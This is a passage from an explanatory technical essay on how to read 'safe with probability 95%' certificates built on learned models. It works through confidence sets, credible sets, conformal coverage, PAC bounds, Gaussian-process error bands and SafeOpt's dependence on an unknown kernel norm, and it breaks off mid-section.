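# What high-probability safety guarantees promise when the probabilities come from learned models

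## What "safe with probability 95%" can mean

A probabilistic certificate is a proved statement that a system meets a stated safety condition with at least a given probability, under listed assumptions. Its usual form is "with probability at least 1 − δ, the system is safe". Here δ is the failure allowance, the probability of error that the proof allows, so δ = 0.05 gives "safe with probability 95%". Researchers in machine learning and control engineering prove such statements about robots, driver-assistance systems, medical image classifiers and AI agents. The probability usually comes from a model fitted to data, because nobody knows exactly how the system and its surroundings behave.

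Engineers would prefer a guarantee without probabilities, but often cannot have one. Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* that if the random disturbances acting on a machine have no upper limit, the machine will leave its safe region at some point with probability 1. Where a limit exists, planning for the worst case can reduce performance. Lee, Han and Chung (2026), in *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, simulated a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead. Replacing the worst-case rule with a probabilistic one raised the highest permitted acceleration by 5.90 m/s² on average.

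"Safe with probability 95%" can express several different mathematical claims. For example, a company's engineers might be tuning the braking controller of a warehouse robot. In each trial, they pick a setting $x$, drive the robot at an obstacle and measure the gap that remains when it stops. The measured gap is $f(x)$ plus some noise, where $f(x)$ is the average gap at setting $x$. A setting is safe if $f(x) \ge 20$ cm. After 40 trials, the engineers choose a setting and report that the robot is safe with probability at least 95%.

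### Taking the sentence apart

The event called "safe" is often narrower than the word suggests. In the example it concerns an average, so the report would remain true even if a robot with an average gap of 20 cm hit a shelf on a day when the floor was slick. This definition is standard. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) analyse algorithms that tune controllers on live machines, and they call an algorithm safe if every setting it tries has a function value above a threshold. Mestres and colleagues instead call a robot safe if it stays inside an allowed region at each of $H$ time steps.

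A probability must refer to something that could have turned out differently, which might be the noise in the 40 trials or the floor and load on today's run. It might also be $f$ itself, if one is willing to describe ignorance by probabilities. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process. *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Henning, 2026) uses a coin toss to show that the border between the two depends on what one measures. If nobody measures the throw, 50/50 is the best anyone can do. If somebody does, one can predict the result from physics, and the remaining uncertainty is about the physics, which one can learn. Similarly, a floor-grip sensor on the warehouse robot would turn part of its run-to-run scatter from aleatoric into epistemic uncertainty.

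Then there is the order of the quantifiers, the words "for every" and "with probability". Suppose the engineers compute a lower limit $\ell(x)$ and an upper limit $u(x)$ for the average gap at each setting. Compare

$$\text{for every } x:\ \ \mathbb{P}\big[\ell(x) \le f(x) \le u(x)\big] \ge 0.95$$

with

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\ell(x) \le f(x) \le u(x)\ \text{ for every } x\big] \ge 0.95.$$

The upper line is a pointwise bound and the lower line is a uniform one. With 100 settings and independent errors, the probability that all the pointwise limits hold at once is only $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%. Engineers who choose the setting with the best lower limit will tend to pick one whose limit is wrong. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) object to several earlier proofs in their field because a bound that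 holds at each point does not automatically hold at a point that the data helped to select.

The guarantee also depends on a list of assumptions, which usually appears some pages away from the headline number. These assumptions commonly fail in two ways. Misspecification means that no hypothesis the model can express matches the process that produced the data. For example, engineers might assume bell-shaped noise when the brakes occasionally lock up. Distribution shift means that the process that produced the data differs from the one the system meets in use. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then meets a Boston winter. In both cases the mathematics is still correct. *Statistical Inference* (2011) places the 0.95 in a "theoretical world" of random variables, and the figure is useful for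 the real robot only to the extent that the theoretical world matches the real one.

### Over repeated datasets: the confidence set

If the engineers repeated all 40 trials many times with $f$ fixed, the noise would differ each time, and so would the band around the estimated curve. If the band contains the whole true curve in at least 95% of repetitions, it is a 95% confidence set. A procedure's coverage is how often its set contains the true value. The engineers use only settings where $\ell(x) \ge 20$ cm, so the robot is safe whenever the band contains the true curve. The probability concerns the process that generates the data, as Fiedler and colleagues stress, and $f$ does not vary. The 95% claim is false if the noise is more extreme than the proof assumes or the true curve is rougher than the method allows.

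The operator, however, has one band from one set of trials. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that a particular band can be given a 95% probability of being right. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) calls the belief that it can the "fundamental confidence fallacy" and illustrates it with a lost submersible. The craft is 10 metres long with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and rescuers must use them to locate the hatch. The interval between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval, because the bubbles come from opposite sides of the hatch half the time. If they surface half a metre apart, the hatch could lie anywhere in a stretch of 9.5 metres, of which the interval covers about 5%. If they surface 9 metres apart, the interval is certain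 to contain the hatch. The rescuers can see the bubbles, so it would be foolish to keep quoting 50% in either case.

Lee (2026) argues in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)* that Neyman's prohibition goes too far. A patient with a positive flu test either has flu or does not, yet a doctor will still use the 81% probability of flu that follows from the test's error rates and a 10% prevalence. On this view, we can also attach 95% to a single band, as long as we are clear about what the probability is conditional on.

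That seems right, but it doesn't settle the submersible case. The doctor's 81% already accounts for the result in front of her, using the prevalence as a prior, whereas the 95% of a confidence set doesn't account for anything particular to the engineers' data. So an operator may use 95% as the probability for today's controller only if nothing in the trial records distinguishes them from typical datasets. Real records often contain something that does, such as a sensor that dropped out halfway through.

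*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) covers about 12 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read confidence intervals, with over 5,700 participants. A common error was to think that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, and seniority did not reliably help.

The 5% refers to the chance that the band is wrong, not to a share of runs. If the band is right, the chosen setting is safe on average on every robot in a fleet, every day. But because the robots all use the same setting, an error in the band at that setting can make all of them unsafe at once.

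### Over hypotheses: the credible set

A Bayesian analysis treats $f$ itself as uncertain. The engineers start with a prior, which gives a probability to each hypothesis about $f$ before any trial. The 40 trials turn it into a posterior, the probabilities that the model gives to its hypotheses after the data are in. A credible set holds a stated share of the posterior, given one dataset, a prior and a model. The certificate becomes

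$$\mathbb{P}\big[f(x) \ge 20\text{ cm} \mid \text{these 40 trials}\big] \ge 0.95.$$

Most people want the sentence to mean this. If the operator accepts the prior and the model, she may bet at 19 to 1 that today's setting is safe. *Optimal error intervals for properties of the quantum state* (2016) judges a confidence interval "by the company it keeps" and a credible interval on its own merits. In the submersible example, a Bayesian 50% interval that starts from equal probability for every hatch position contains the hatch exactly half the time, however far apart the bubbles are.

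But in that example the model of the bubbles was exactly right. Two engineers with different priors could compute 97% and 80% from the same 40 trials without either making an arithmetic mistake. If the prior assumes that braking performance changes smoothly with the setting, the posterior will give high confidence to predictions for settings between the tested ones, even one where the robot's frame resonates and the assumption fails. *Six textbook mistakes in data analysis* (2022) notes that credible intervals, computed over many datasets, will not usually contain the truth at their stated rate. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) warns that an interval may be narrow only because its background assumptions are faulty, and extends the warning to Bayesian intervals.

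So a wrong prior or a misspecified model can make this 95% a poor guide to the robot's safety even when the inference is exact. Rudner and Toner note that exact Bayesian inference is infeasible for modern neural networks, and the approximations used instead are not guaranteed to represent the model's uncertainty accurately.

### Over calibration data and a new case together: marginal coverage

The company might stop asking about $f$ and ask about the next run. It freezes the controller, adds a program that predicts the stopping distance, and makes some further runs to see how far off the predictions are. From those errors it computes a safety margin. The robot then starts braking early enough to stop short of the obstacle even if the prediction is wrong by the full margin. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for computing such margins from past errors, gives

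$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{calibration runs, new run}}\big[\text{the margin suffices}\big] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where α is the customary symbol for the failure allowance in this setting. No model of the robot has to be right. The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the joint distribution of the calibration cases and the new case does not depend on their order. Worn brakes or a new floor coating would break it.

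The subscript means that the probability averages over the calibration runs as well as the new one, as though the company recalibrated before every run, which nobody does. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect on coverage in a task of sorting images of colon tissue into nine types, with a promised coverage of 90%. Coverage averaged over many calibration sets exceeded 90%, but with only ten images per set, 19% of the sets gave less than 85%. This shortfall disappeared with 200 images per set.

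A hand calculation comes close to that 19%. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.1, the standard rule takes the largest of the ten errors as the margin. If the cases are independent and there are no ties, the margin covers less than 85% of future cases exactly when all ten errors fall among the smallest 85% of possible errors, which has probability $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$. The average coverage is 10/11, or about 91%, so the guarantee is true, but it describes the average over calibration sets, not the particular set the company has. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the same distinction for robots between expected coverage over repeated draws of the calibration set, where the guarantee holds, and the coverage of any one set, which varies.

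The 95% is also an average over situations. Suppose 90% of runs are on dry floors, where the margin suffices 99% of the time, and 10% are on wet floors, where it suffices 59% of the time. Overall coverage is $0.9 \times 0.99 + 0.1 \times 0.59 = 0.95$. The certificate is true, but about two in five wet-floor runs exceed their margin, so an operator who knows the floor is wet cannot infer that the margin will suffice with probability 95%.

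*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) cites results published in 2012 showing that no method can give a useful guarantee for each particular input from a finite calibration set without assumptions about the distribution. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) applies this to robotics. The only region that would satisfy such a guarantee for every specific movement is the trivial one that contains all outcomes, so the paper's method gives guarantees for groups of similar situations instead. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), Vovk set up the framework in 2012 that separates coverage given the calibration data from coverage given the new case.

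### Over new cases, for most calibration sets: the two-level guarantee

A company that calibrates once and then drives for a year needs a statement about the calibration set it has. It can get one at the price of a second probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{calibration runs}}\Big[\ \mathbb{P}_{\text{new run}}\big[\text{unsafe} \mid \text{calibration runs}\big] \le \alpha\ \Big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The inner probability is a failure rate in use. The outer probability is the chance that the calibration data were good enough for that rate to be as low as claimed. Authors often call such results PAC ("probably approximately correct"). Lee and colleagues chose this form for their cruise control because the car uses the same calibration dataset for the whole drive.

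When α = δ = 0.05, a bound set at the largest of $n$ errors needs at least 59 runs. By the same arithmetic as before, it covers less than 95% of future runs with probability $0.95^n$, which first drops below 0.05 at $n = 59$. The general-purpose correction that Lee and colleagues use needs at least 600 runs, because it requires $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)} < \alpha$.

In *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to a simulated robot that uses a camera to steer through furnished rooms. The robot's navigation policy alone avoided unsafe states in only about 30% of runs. They added a neural network that estimates whether the robot can still stop in time, and used calibration runs to choose the threshold at which it brakes. Their theorem bounds the share of unsafe runs with high probability over the calibration data. When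 they allowed up to 10% of runs to be unsafe, the robot stayed within that limit. They note that the guarantee requires calibration and use to follow the same distribution, and that the proof does not cover moving from the simulator to a real building.

This reading therefore fails under distribution shift, as the marginal one does, and it also fails when cases depend on each other. In the cruise-control study, the lead car's acceleration at each instant is an independent draw. Under that condition, 99.97% of 10,000 simulated trials met the safety target, where the certificate required 85%. Real accelerations are not independent, because a driver who is braking now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later.

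For today's run, the operator can infer that at most 5% of runs under unchanged conditions are unsafe, unless the calibration data were unlucky, which has a probability of at most 5%. The overall probability of an unsafe run is therefore at most $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.05$, or 9.75%, so a "95%/95%" guarantee is roughly equivalent to a single 90% guarantee. It still describes the average run, and the puddle remains a problem.

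Some procedures may decline to issue a certificate. For one such procedure, Wu and colleagues prove that, with confidence at least $1-\delta$ over the samples, *if* the procedure accepts, *then* the system is safe to the stated degree. This limits how often the procedure issues a false certificate across all datasets, but not what fraction of the certificates it issues are false. If δ is 0.05 and the procedure accepts only one dataset in ten, up to half of the certificates it issues could be false without contradicting the theorem.

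### Calibrated and useless

Calibration, in the sense of a property of forecasts, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events given 90%, about 90% occur. Rudner and Toner use a program that looks for disease in retinal scans. If it is calibrated, half of the scans to which it gives a 50% chance of disease show disease, and so do eight in ten of those at 80%. In symbols, following Park and colleagues, with $\hat p$ the stated probability of an event,

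$$\mathbb{P}\big[\text{event} \mid \hat p = t\big] = t \quad \text{for every value } t \text{ that occurs.}$$

Suppose one in a thousand of the warehouse robot's actions ends in a collision, and a forecaster gives every action a 0.1% chance of collision. The only value of $t$ that occurs is 0.1%, which matches the collision frequency, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts are no help to a guardrail, a run-time check that blocks an action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1% blocks nothing and lets every collision through, while a threshold below 0.1% blocks every action, so the robot stands still.

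A second forecaster gives two actions in each thousand a 50% chance of collision and the rest zero, and on average one of the two does collide. She is also calibrated, and a guardrail using her forecasts stops every collision, with one needless halt per thousand actions. The two forecasters differ in whether their stated probabilities change with the danger. Calibration doesn't measure this, so it has to be tested separately.

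### One action or a working life

The last ambiguity is about time. Take a robot that is safe with probability 99.9% on each action, and let it perform 1,000 actions whose outcomes are independent. The probability that all of them are safe is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$. There is a 63% chance of at least one failure. To be 95% sure of a clean record over the same 1,000 actions, the company would need a failure probability per action of at most

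$$1 - 0.95^{1/1000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about one in 19,500.

Mestres and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for controllers. If each step, from any safe state, keeps the system safe with probability at least $1-\delta$, then $H$ steps are all safe with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$. In their simulation of a four-legged robot in a corridor, $\delta$ was 0.1 and $H$ was 20, so the theorem guaranteed only a 12% probability of a safe run, though the simulated robot did far better. For the versions that learn the disturbances from samples, the confidence also fell, from 99% per step to 80% over the 20 steps.

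The 63% lifetime risk assumes that actions fail independently. Without that assumption, 99.9% safety per action is compatible with a lifetime risk as low as 0.1% or as high as 100%. The risk is 0.1% if all failures have one cause, so that either every action fails or none does. It is 100% if exactly one of the thousand actions fails, and each is equally likely to be the one.

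## Gaussian process bounds and safe experimentation

A confidence set for the braking curve requires a procedure that turns 40 noisy trials into a band around all of $f$, including at settings nobody has tried. Researchers who tune controllers from trials mostly use Gaussian process regression for this, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), a review that covers 110 studies on real hardware. The method gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every setting. The band is the estimate plus or minus $\beta$ standard deviations, so the safety argument depends on the choice of $\beta$.

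### From trials to a curve with error bars

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite number of settings have a joint normal distribution. Its kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance between the values at two settings. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the typical distance of the curve from its prior mean, and the length scale $\ell$ is roughly how far one must turn the dial before the old value stops helping to predict the new one. For the braking controller, the engineers might subtract a typical gap of 30 cm from every measurement to make the prior mean zero, and choose $s = 10$ cm.

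After trials at $x_1,\dots,x_t$ with measurements $y_1,\dots,y_t$, the posterior mean and variance at any setting $x$ are

$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

The estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements, $\sum_i w_i y_i$, with weights $\mathbf{w} = (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x)$. The matrix $K_t$ holds the covariances among the tested settings, the vector $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the tested settings, and $\lambda$ is the noise variance the engineers assume.

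If a single trial, with $\lambda = 1$ cm², gives a gap 8 cm longer than typical, the estimate at the tested setting is 7.9 cm above typical, with a standard deviation of 1.0 cm. One length scale away, the estimate is 4.8 cm above typical, with a standard deviation of 8.0 cm. Three length scales away, the trial has almost no influence, and the standard deviation is back to 10 cm.

The formula for $\sigma_t^2$ does not include the measurements $\mathbf{y}_t$. With the kernel held fixed, the standard deviation depends only on where the engineers measured and what they assumed beforehand, so it stays the same however badly the measurements fit those assumptions.

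### A band that holds everywhere at once

If $f$ really were a draw from this Gaussian process, it would lie within two standard deviations of the estimate with posterior probability 95% at any one setting. That is a pointwise credible interval, and an algorithm that uses the data to choose its next setting needs a uniform bound. It also needs the bound to survive each new trial:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\ \text{ for all } x \text{ and all } t\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

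The probability is over the measurement noise while $f$ stays fixed, as Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) emphasise in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*. This is true of any confidence set. The Gaussian process is used only to compute the band, and $f$ need not be a sample from it.

A multiplier that achieves this, which Fiedler and colleagues take from a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, is

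$$\beta_t = \|f\|_k + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\Big(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Big) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The first term is the norm of $f$ in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains the weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i \alpha_i k(\cdot,x_i)$, and their limits. The squared norm of such a sum is $\|f\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$. With $s = 10$ cm, a single bump 10 cm high has norm 1. Steep curves have large norms. A curve that changes by 10 cm over one length scale has a norm of at least 1.1, and one that changes by 10 cm over a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 10.

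Most of the formula follows from a short calculation. Since $y_i = f(x_i)+\epsilon_i$, the error splits in two, a step that Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) also take in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*:

$$f(x)-\mu_t(x) = \Big[f(x) - \sum_i w_i f(x_i)\Big] - \sum_i w_i\epsilon_i.$$

The bracket is the error that would remain with perfect measurements. In an RKHS, evaluating a function at $x$ amounts to taking its inner product with $k(\cdot,x)$, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

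$$\Big|f(x)-\sum_i w_i f(x_i)\Big| \le \|f\|_k\,\Big\|k(\cdot,x)-\sum_i w_i k(\cdot,x_i)\Big\|_k = \|f\|_k\sqrt{\sigma_t^2(x)-\lambda\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is at most $\|f\|_k\,\sigma_t(x)$. The quantity under the root cannot be negative, so $\sum_i w_i^2 \le \sigma_t^2(x)/\lambda$. If the noise terms are independent with standard deviation $R$ and the settings were fixed in advance, the second sum therefore has a standard deviation of at most $(R/\sqrt{\lambda})\,\sigma_t(x)$. Both parts of the error are proportional to $\sigma_t(x)$, which explains the shape of the band.

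The square root in the formula makes the noise part hold with the required probability. The theorem allows any noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The term $2\ln(1/\delta)$ would nearly be enough for one setting fixed in advance. The log-determinant, which grows as the trials become more informative, extends the guarantee to all settings and all times, even though the algorithm chooses each setting after seeing earlier results.

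Suppose $R = 1$ cm, $\lambda = 1$ cm², the norm is 10, $\delta$ is 1% and there have been 20 trials. If all 20 used the same setting, the log-determinant is 7.6 and $\beta$ is 14.1. If the settings were far enough apart to be uncorrelated, the log-determinant is 92 and $\beta$ is 20.1. Cutting $\delta$ a hundredfold, to 0.01%, adds at most 1.0 to either value of $\beta$, while doubling the norm adds 10. A very small failure allowance therefore requires only a slightly larger $\beta$, provided that one knows the norm.

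### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm built on such a band, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They tried it on movie recommendation and on therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. Others have since used it or its variants to tune quadrotors, legged robots and deep brain stimulation. The user supplies a safety threshold $h$, at least one setting already known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how steeply $f$ can change. Each round has four steps.

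1. Update the band. The algorithm intersects the new band with all earlier ones, which gives a lower limit $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper limit $u_t(x)$.
2. Extend the safe set. A setting $x'$ joins if some setting $x$ that was already in the set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge h$.
3. Within the safe set, find the maximizers, whose upper limit is at least as high as the best lower limit, and the expanders, for which $u_t(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge h$ for some $x'$ outside the set.
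4. Try the maximizer or expander with the widest band.

Maximizers are settings that might be the best one, and expanders are settings that might reveal new safe ones. For the warehouse robot, the threshold $h$ is 20 cm. Suppose the gap changes by at most 3 cm per notch of the dial, and the band at notch 5 runs from 26 to 32 cm. The lower limit is 6 cm above the threshold, so every setting within two notches of notch 5 is safe. The upper limit is 12 cm above the threshold, so if the true gap were that long, every setting within four notches would be safe. Notch 5 is therefore an expander as long as some setting within four notches is still outside the safe set.

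The safety proof is by induction. If the band contains $f$ and every setting in the old safe set is safe, then every setting $x'$ that joins satisfies $f(x') \ge f(x) - L|x-x'| \ge h$ for some $x$ in the old set. The only random event is whether the band contains $f$ throughout, so the failure allowance $\delta$ covers the entire campaign, however many trials it has. This is an advantage over per-step guarantees, which weaken as the steps add up.

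### What happens with β = 2

Hardly anyone has run the algorithm with a $\beta$ that the theorem supports. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants before theirs that did. Practitioners usually set $\beta$ to 2, 3 or 4 instead, and Stenger and colleagues found in 2026 that most practical applications still use a constant such as 2 or 3. They note that this often invalidates the guarantees, though it may still make the algorithm usefully "cautious". A value of 2 is familiar from the pointwise credible interval, but the constant is not derived from the robot's properties. It also stays fixed as trials accumulate, whereas the multiplier in the theorem grows.

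Fiedler and colleagues tested whether this matters by generating 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with norm exactly 10. For each function they simulated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. The band missed part of the function in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

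That standard deviation is close to the maximum of about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 with this average, which means that many functions broke the band almost always or almost never. One likely reason is that all measurements came from between 0 and 1, while the check ran from −2 to 2. Far from the data, the band is the prior mean plus or minus two prior standard deviations, so a function that leaves it there will do so in nearly every dataset, and repeating the trials would not reveal the problem.

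A function can leave its confidence band without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt itself. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average, which made part of the range unsafe, and gave SafeOpt a Lipschitz constant 10% above the one measured on the function. On one function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs with $\beta = 2$ tried at least one unsafe setting. No runs did when $\beta$ came from the valid formula with the true norm and $\delta = 0.01$. With the same formula but the norm wrongly set to 2.5, 1,338 runs did, although the guarantee allowed at most 1%.

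This function was the worst of the 100. The results for all of them show the price of safety as well:

| Band used by SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average over functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Progress from threshold to optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Valid β, norm set to 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Valid β, true norm of 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
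| Valid β, norm set to 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

The average failure rate of 3.95% is a better guide than 28.62% to what a user with a random problem from this collection would see. But the theorem's 1% limit applies to every function with the stated norm, and a user has only one function. The results for a norm of 2.5 are more worrying in this respect, because the average of 0.859% is below the limit even though the failure rate on one function was 13 times the limit. The method would therefore have passed a benchmark that pooled the 100 functions.

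The third row also shows how conservative the valid band is. It allowed 1% of runs to be unsafe and none were, but the algorithm never started in three out of ten runs.

### Why nobody knows the norm

The researchers knew the norm in the simulations because they had set it to 10. An engineer with a real robot must find an upper bound $B$ on the norm of a function she has not yet measured. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and concluded that none currently lets an engineer calculate such a bound from realistic knowledge in non-trivial cases. For example, one description treats the norm as an energy that weights high frequencies heavily. This explains why wiggly functions have large norms, but to use it an engineer would have to know the entire frequency spectrum of her braking curve.

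Measurements do not give an upper bound on the true function's norm either. They give only a lower bound, which the regression method can compute by finding the function with the smallest norm among all those that pass through the measured points. The true function could still have a narrow spike between two tested settings, which would leave every measurement unchanged and could make the norm arbitrarily large.

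The norm also depends on both the function and the kernel. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norm of the sine wave $\sin(2\pi x)$ between −1 and 1 as 4.5, 21.2 and 64.7 under three standard kernels of increasing smoothness. For the squared exponential kernel, the space contains only analytic functions, which are so smooth that any short stretch determines the rest. A braking curve with a kink where the wheels begin to lock therefore has no finite norm in that space. The theorem also takes the kernel as given, whereas engineers often fit its length scale to the same data.

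Engineers will naturally guess a high norm, which makes it harder for SafeOpt to start. After one trial with $\delta = 0.01$ and the noise figures used above, a norm of 10 gives a $\beta$ of 13.7, and the lower limit at the tested setting is 13.7 cm below the estimate. With a threshold of 20 cm, the first setting needs an estimated gap of almost 34 cm before SafeOpt can add any neighbours. If the engineers guess 20 to be careful, it needs nearly 44 cm. With the customary $\beta = 2$, it needs 22 cm. Repeating the trial narrows the band only in proportion to the square root of the number of repetitions. Over two thirds of the runs in the bottom row of the table never got started because the required gap was so large.

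Guessing high also requires knowing roughly what counts as high. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a true norm of 5, in which SafeOpt misses the optimum when the guess is 25 and tries unsafe settings when the guess is 1. Engineers have no experience that would help them choose among these numbers.

Reed and colleagues regard the problem as less serious, writing that existing techniques can bound the norm, if conservatively. They use limits on the noise to reduce the effect of a loose bound. Their probabilistic bound holds at each setting separately, so it would not support an algorithm that chooses settings based on the data, though their deterministic bound would. Both bounds still contain $B$. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, from the end of 2025, also assumes a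 known norm.

### Estimating the norm from data

Even if data alone give no upper bound on the function's norm, data plus a further assumption might. The method in *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, computes the norm of each, and uses the average plus a margin for sampling error as the bound. The guarantee doesn't require a direct guess at the real function's norm, but it rests on another guess, that the average norm over infinitely many such random functions is at least as large.

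The 2025 method by Tokmak and colleagues instead assumes that the norm of the real function and the norms of the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A random norm ranked high enough will then probably exceed the real norm. With 1,000 random functions and the settings of their experiments, the algorithm can discard nearly 80 of the largest norms and use the next one as its bound. With 99% confidence, the probability that every trial is safe is then at least $0.9 \times 0.99 = 0.891$. The allowed failure probability is now about 11%, mostly because the chosen norm may be lower than the real one.

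In a test on 200 synthetic functions, the estimated norm was too low twice, well within the 10% allowed. The method also improved a controller for a real pendulum in 30 trials, none of them unsafe. But the synthetic test is easier than it looks. The random functions used for the estimate have about 500 bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1. For a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, this gives a typical norm of about $\sqrt{500/3} \approx 13$ before any data come in, while the test functions had norms between 1 and 10. Early on, when few measurements constrain the random functions, the estimate is high mainly because of how the researchers set up the generator. A function with a norm of 50 would be a much harder test.

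Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to nature's distribution, that generating random functions imposes a prior on $f$, and that they are therefore "essentially" in the Bayesian setting. So "safe with probability 0.891" no longer means what it did in SafeOpt, where the probability was only over the noise.

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without using random functions. They fit a smooth curve through increasingly dense grids of points, measure how fast the curve's norm grows, and extrapolate to the limit. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, recent theorems in approximation theory give the exact rate of this growth, but only in the limit of infinitely dense grids. The estimates are very good, but for the sine wave under the roughest of the three kernels, the estimated upper bound was 4.49873, which is below the true norm of 4.49880 by less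 than two thousandths of a percent.

The method, however, needs noise-free measurements, permission to measure anywhere, and up to 513 points in one dimension or 6,561 in two. Engineers can meet these conditions when they want a fast approximation to a slow controller that they can already run on a computer. The warehouse robot does not meet them, because each measurement is noisy and the whole difficulty is that some settings are unsafe to try.

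### Treating the curve as random

One can also adopt the Bayesian reading openly. In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) assume that $f$ is a draw from the Gaussian process and that the noise is normal. The norm then disappears from the bound. They lay a grid of $M$ points over the settings. At each point, given the data, $f(x)$ is normal with mean $\mu(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, so it is more than $c$ standard deviations away with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta/M$ and adding up over the grid gives

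$$c = \sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)}.$$

A small extra term covers the gaps between grid points. It uses a Lipschitz constant for $f$, which also follows, with high probability, from the assumption that $f$ is a draw from the Gaussian process. A finer grid shrinks this term, and $c$ grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

With 1,000 grid points and $\delta = 0.01$, $c$ is 4.8. If the band has to hold through 20 rounds of trials, dividing $\delta$ by 20 raises $c$ to 5.4. The corresponding multipliers in the fixed-function theorem were 14 to 20, so this band is about a third as wide. The engineers can also compute all of it.

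They give up the assurance about one fixed curve. $\delta$ now bounds the failure rate averaged over curves drawn from the prior, so a robot whose curve is unusual under that prior may fail far more often than $\delta$. Fiedler and colleagues reject the approach for hard safety requirements for this reason. Their objection is a good one for the first robot of its kind, but it seems too strict if the engineers have tuned dozens of similar robots and found that their curves look like draws from the prior.

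The two theorems also make incompatible assumptions about $f$. Under the squared exponential kernel, the squared norm of a random draw is a sum of infinitely many independent terms, each with mean 1, so it is infinite with probability 1. The prior of Lederer and colleagues therefore gives probability zero to the set of functions with finite norm, so if $f$ is drawn from that prior, the fixed-function theorem almost surely does not apply. The same software can produce the posterior mean and standard deviation for both certificates, so readers can't tell which assumption a certificate depends on if a report gives only the kernel and "95%".

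### Safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

The remaining option is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety argument. Fiedler and colleagues do this in an algorithm called LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization). It keeps SafeOpt's search but changes the rule for the safe set. After a trial at $x_t$ with measurement $y_t$, a setting $x$ joins the set if

$$y_t - E - L\,|x_t-x| \ge h,$$

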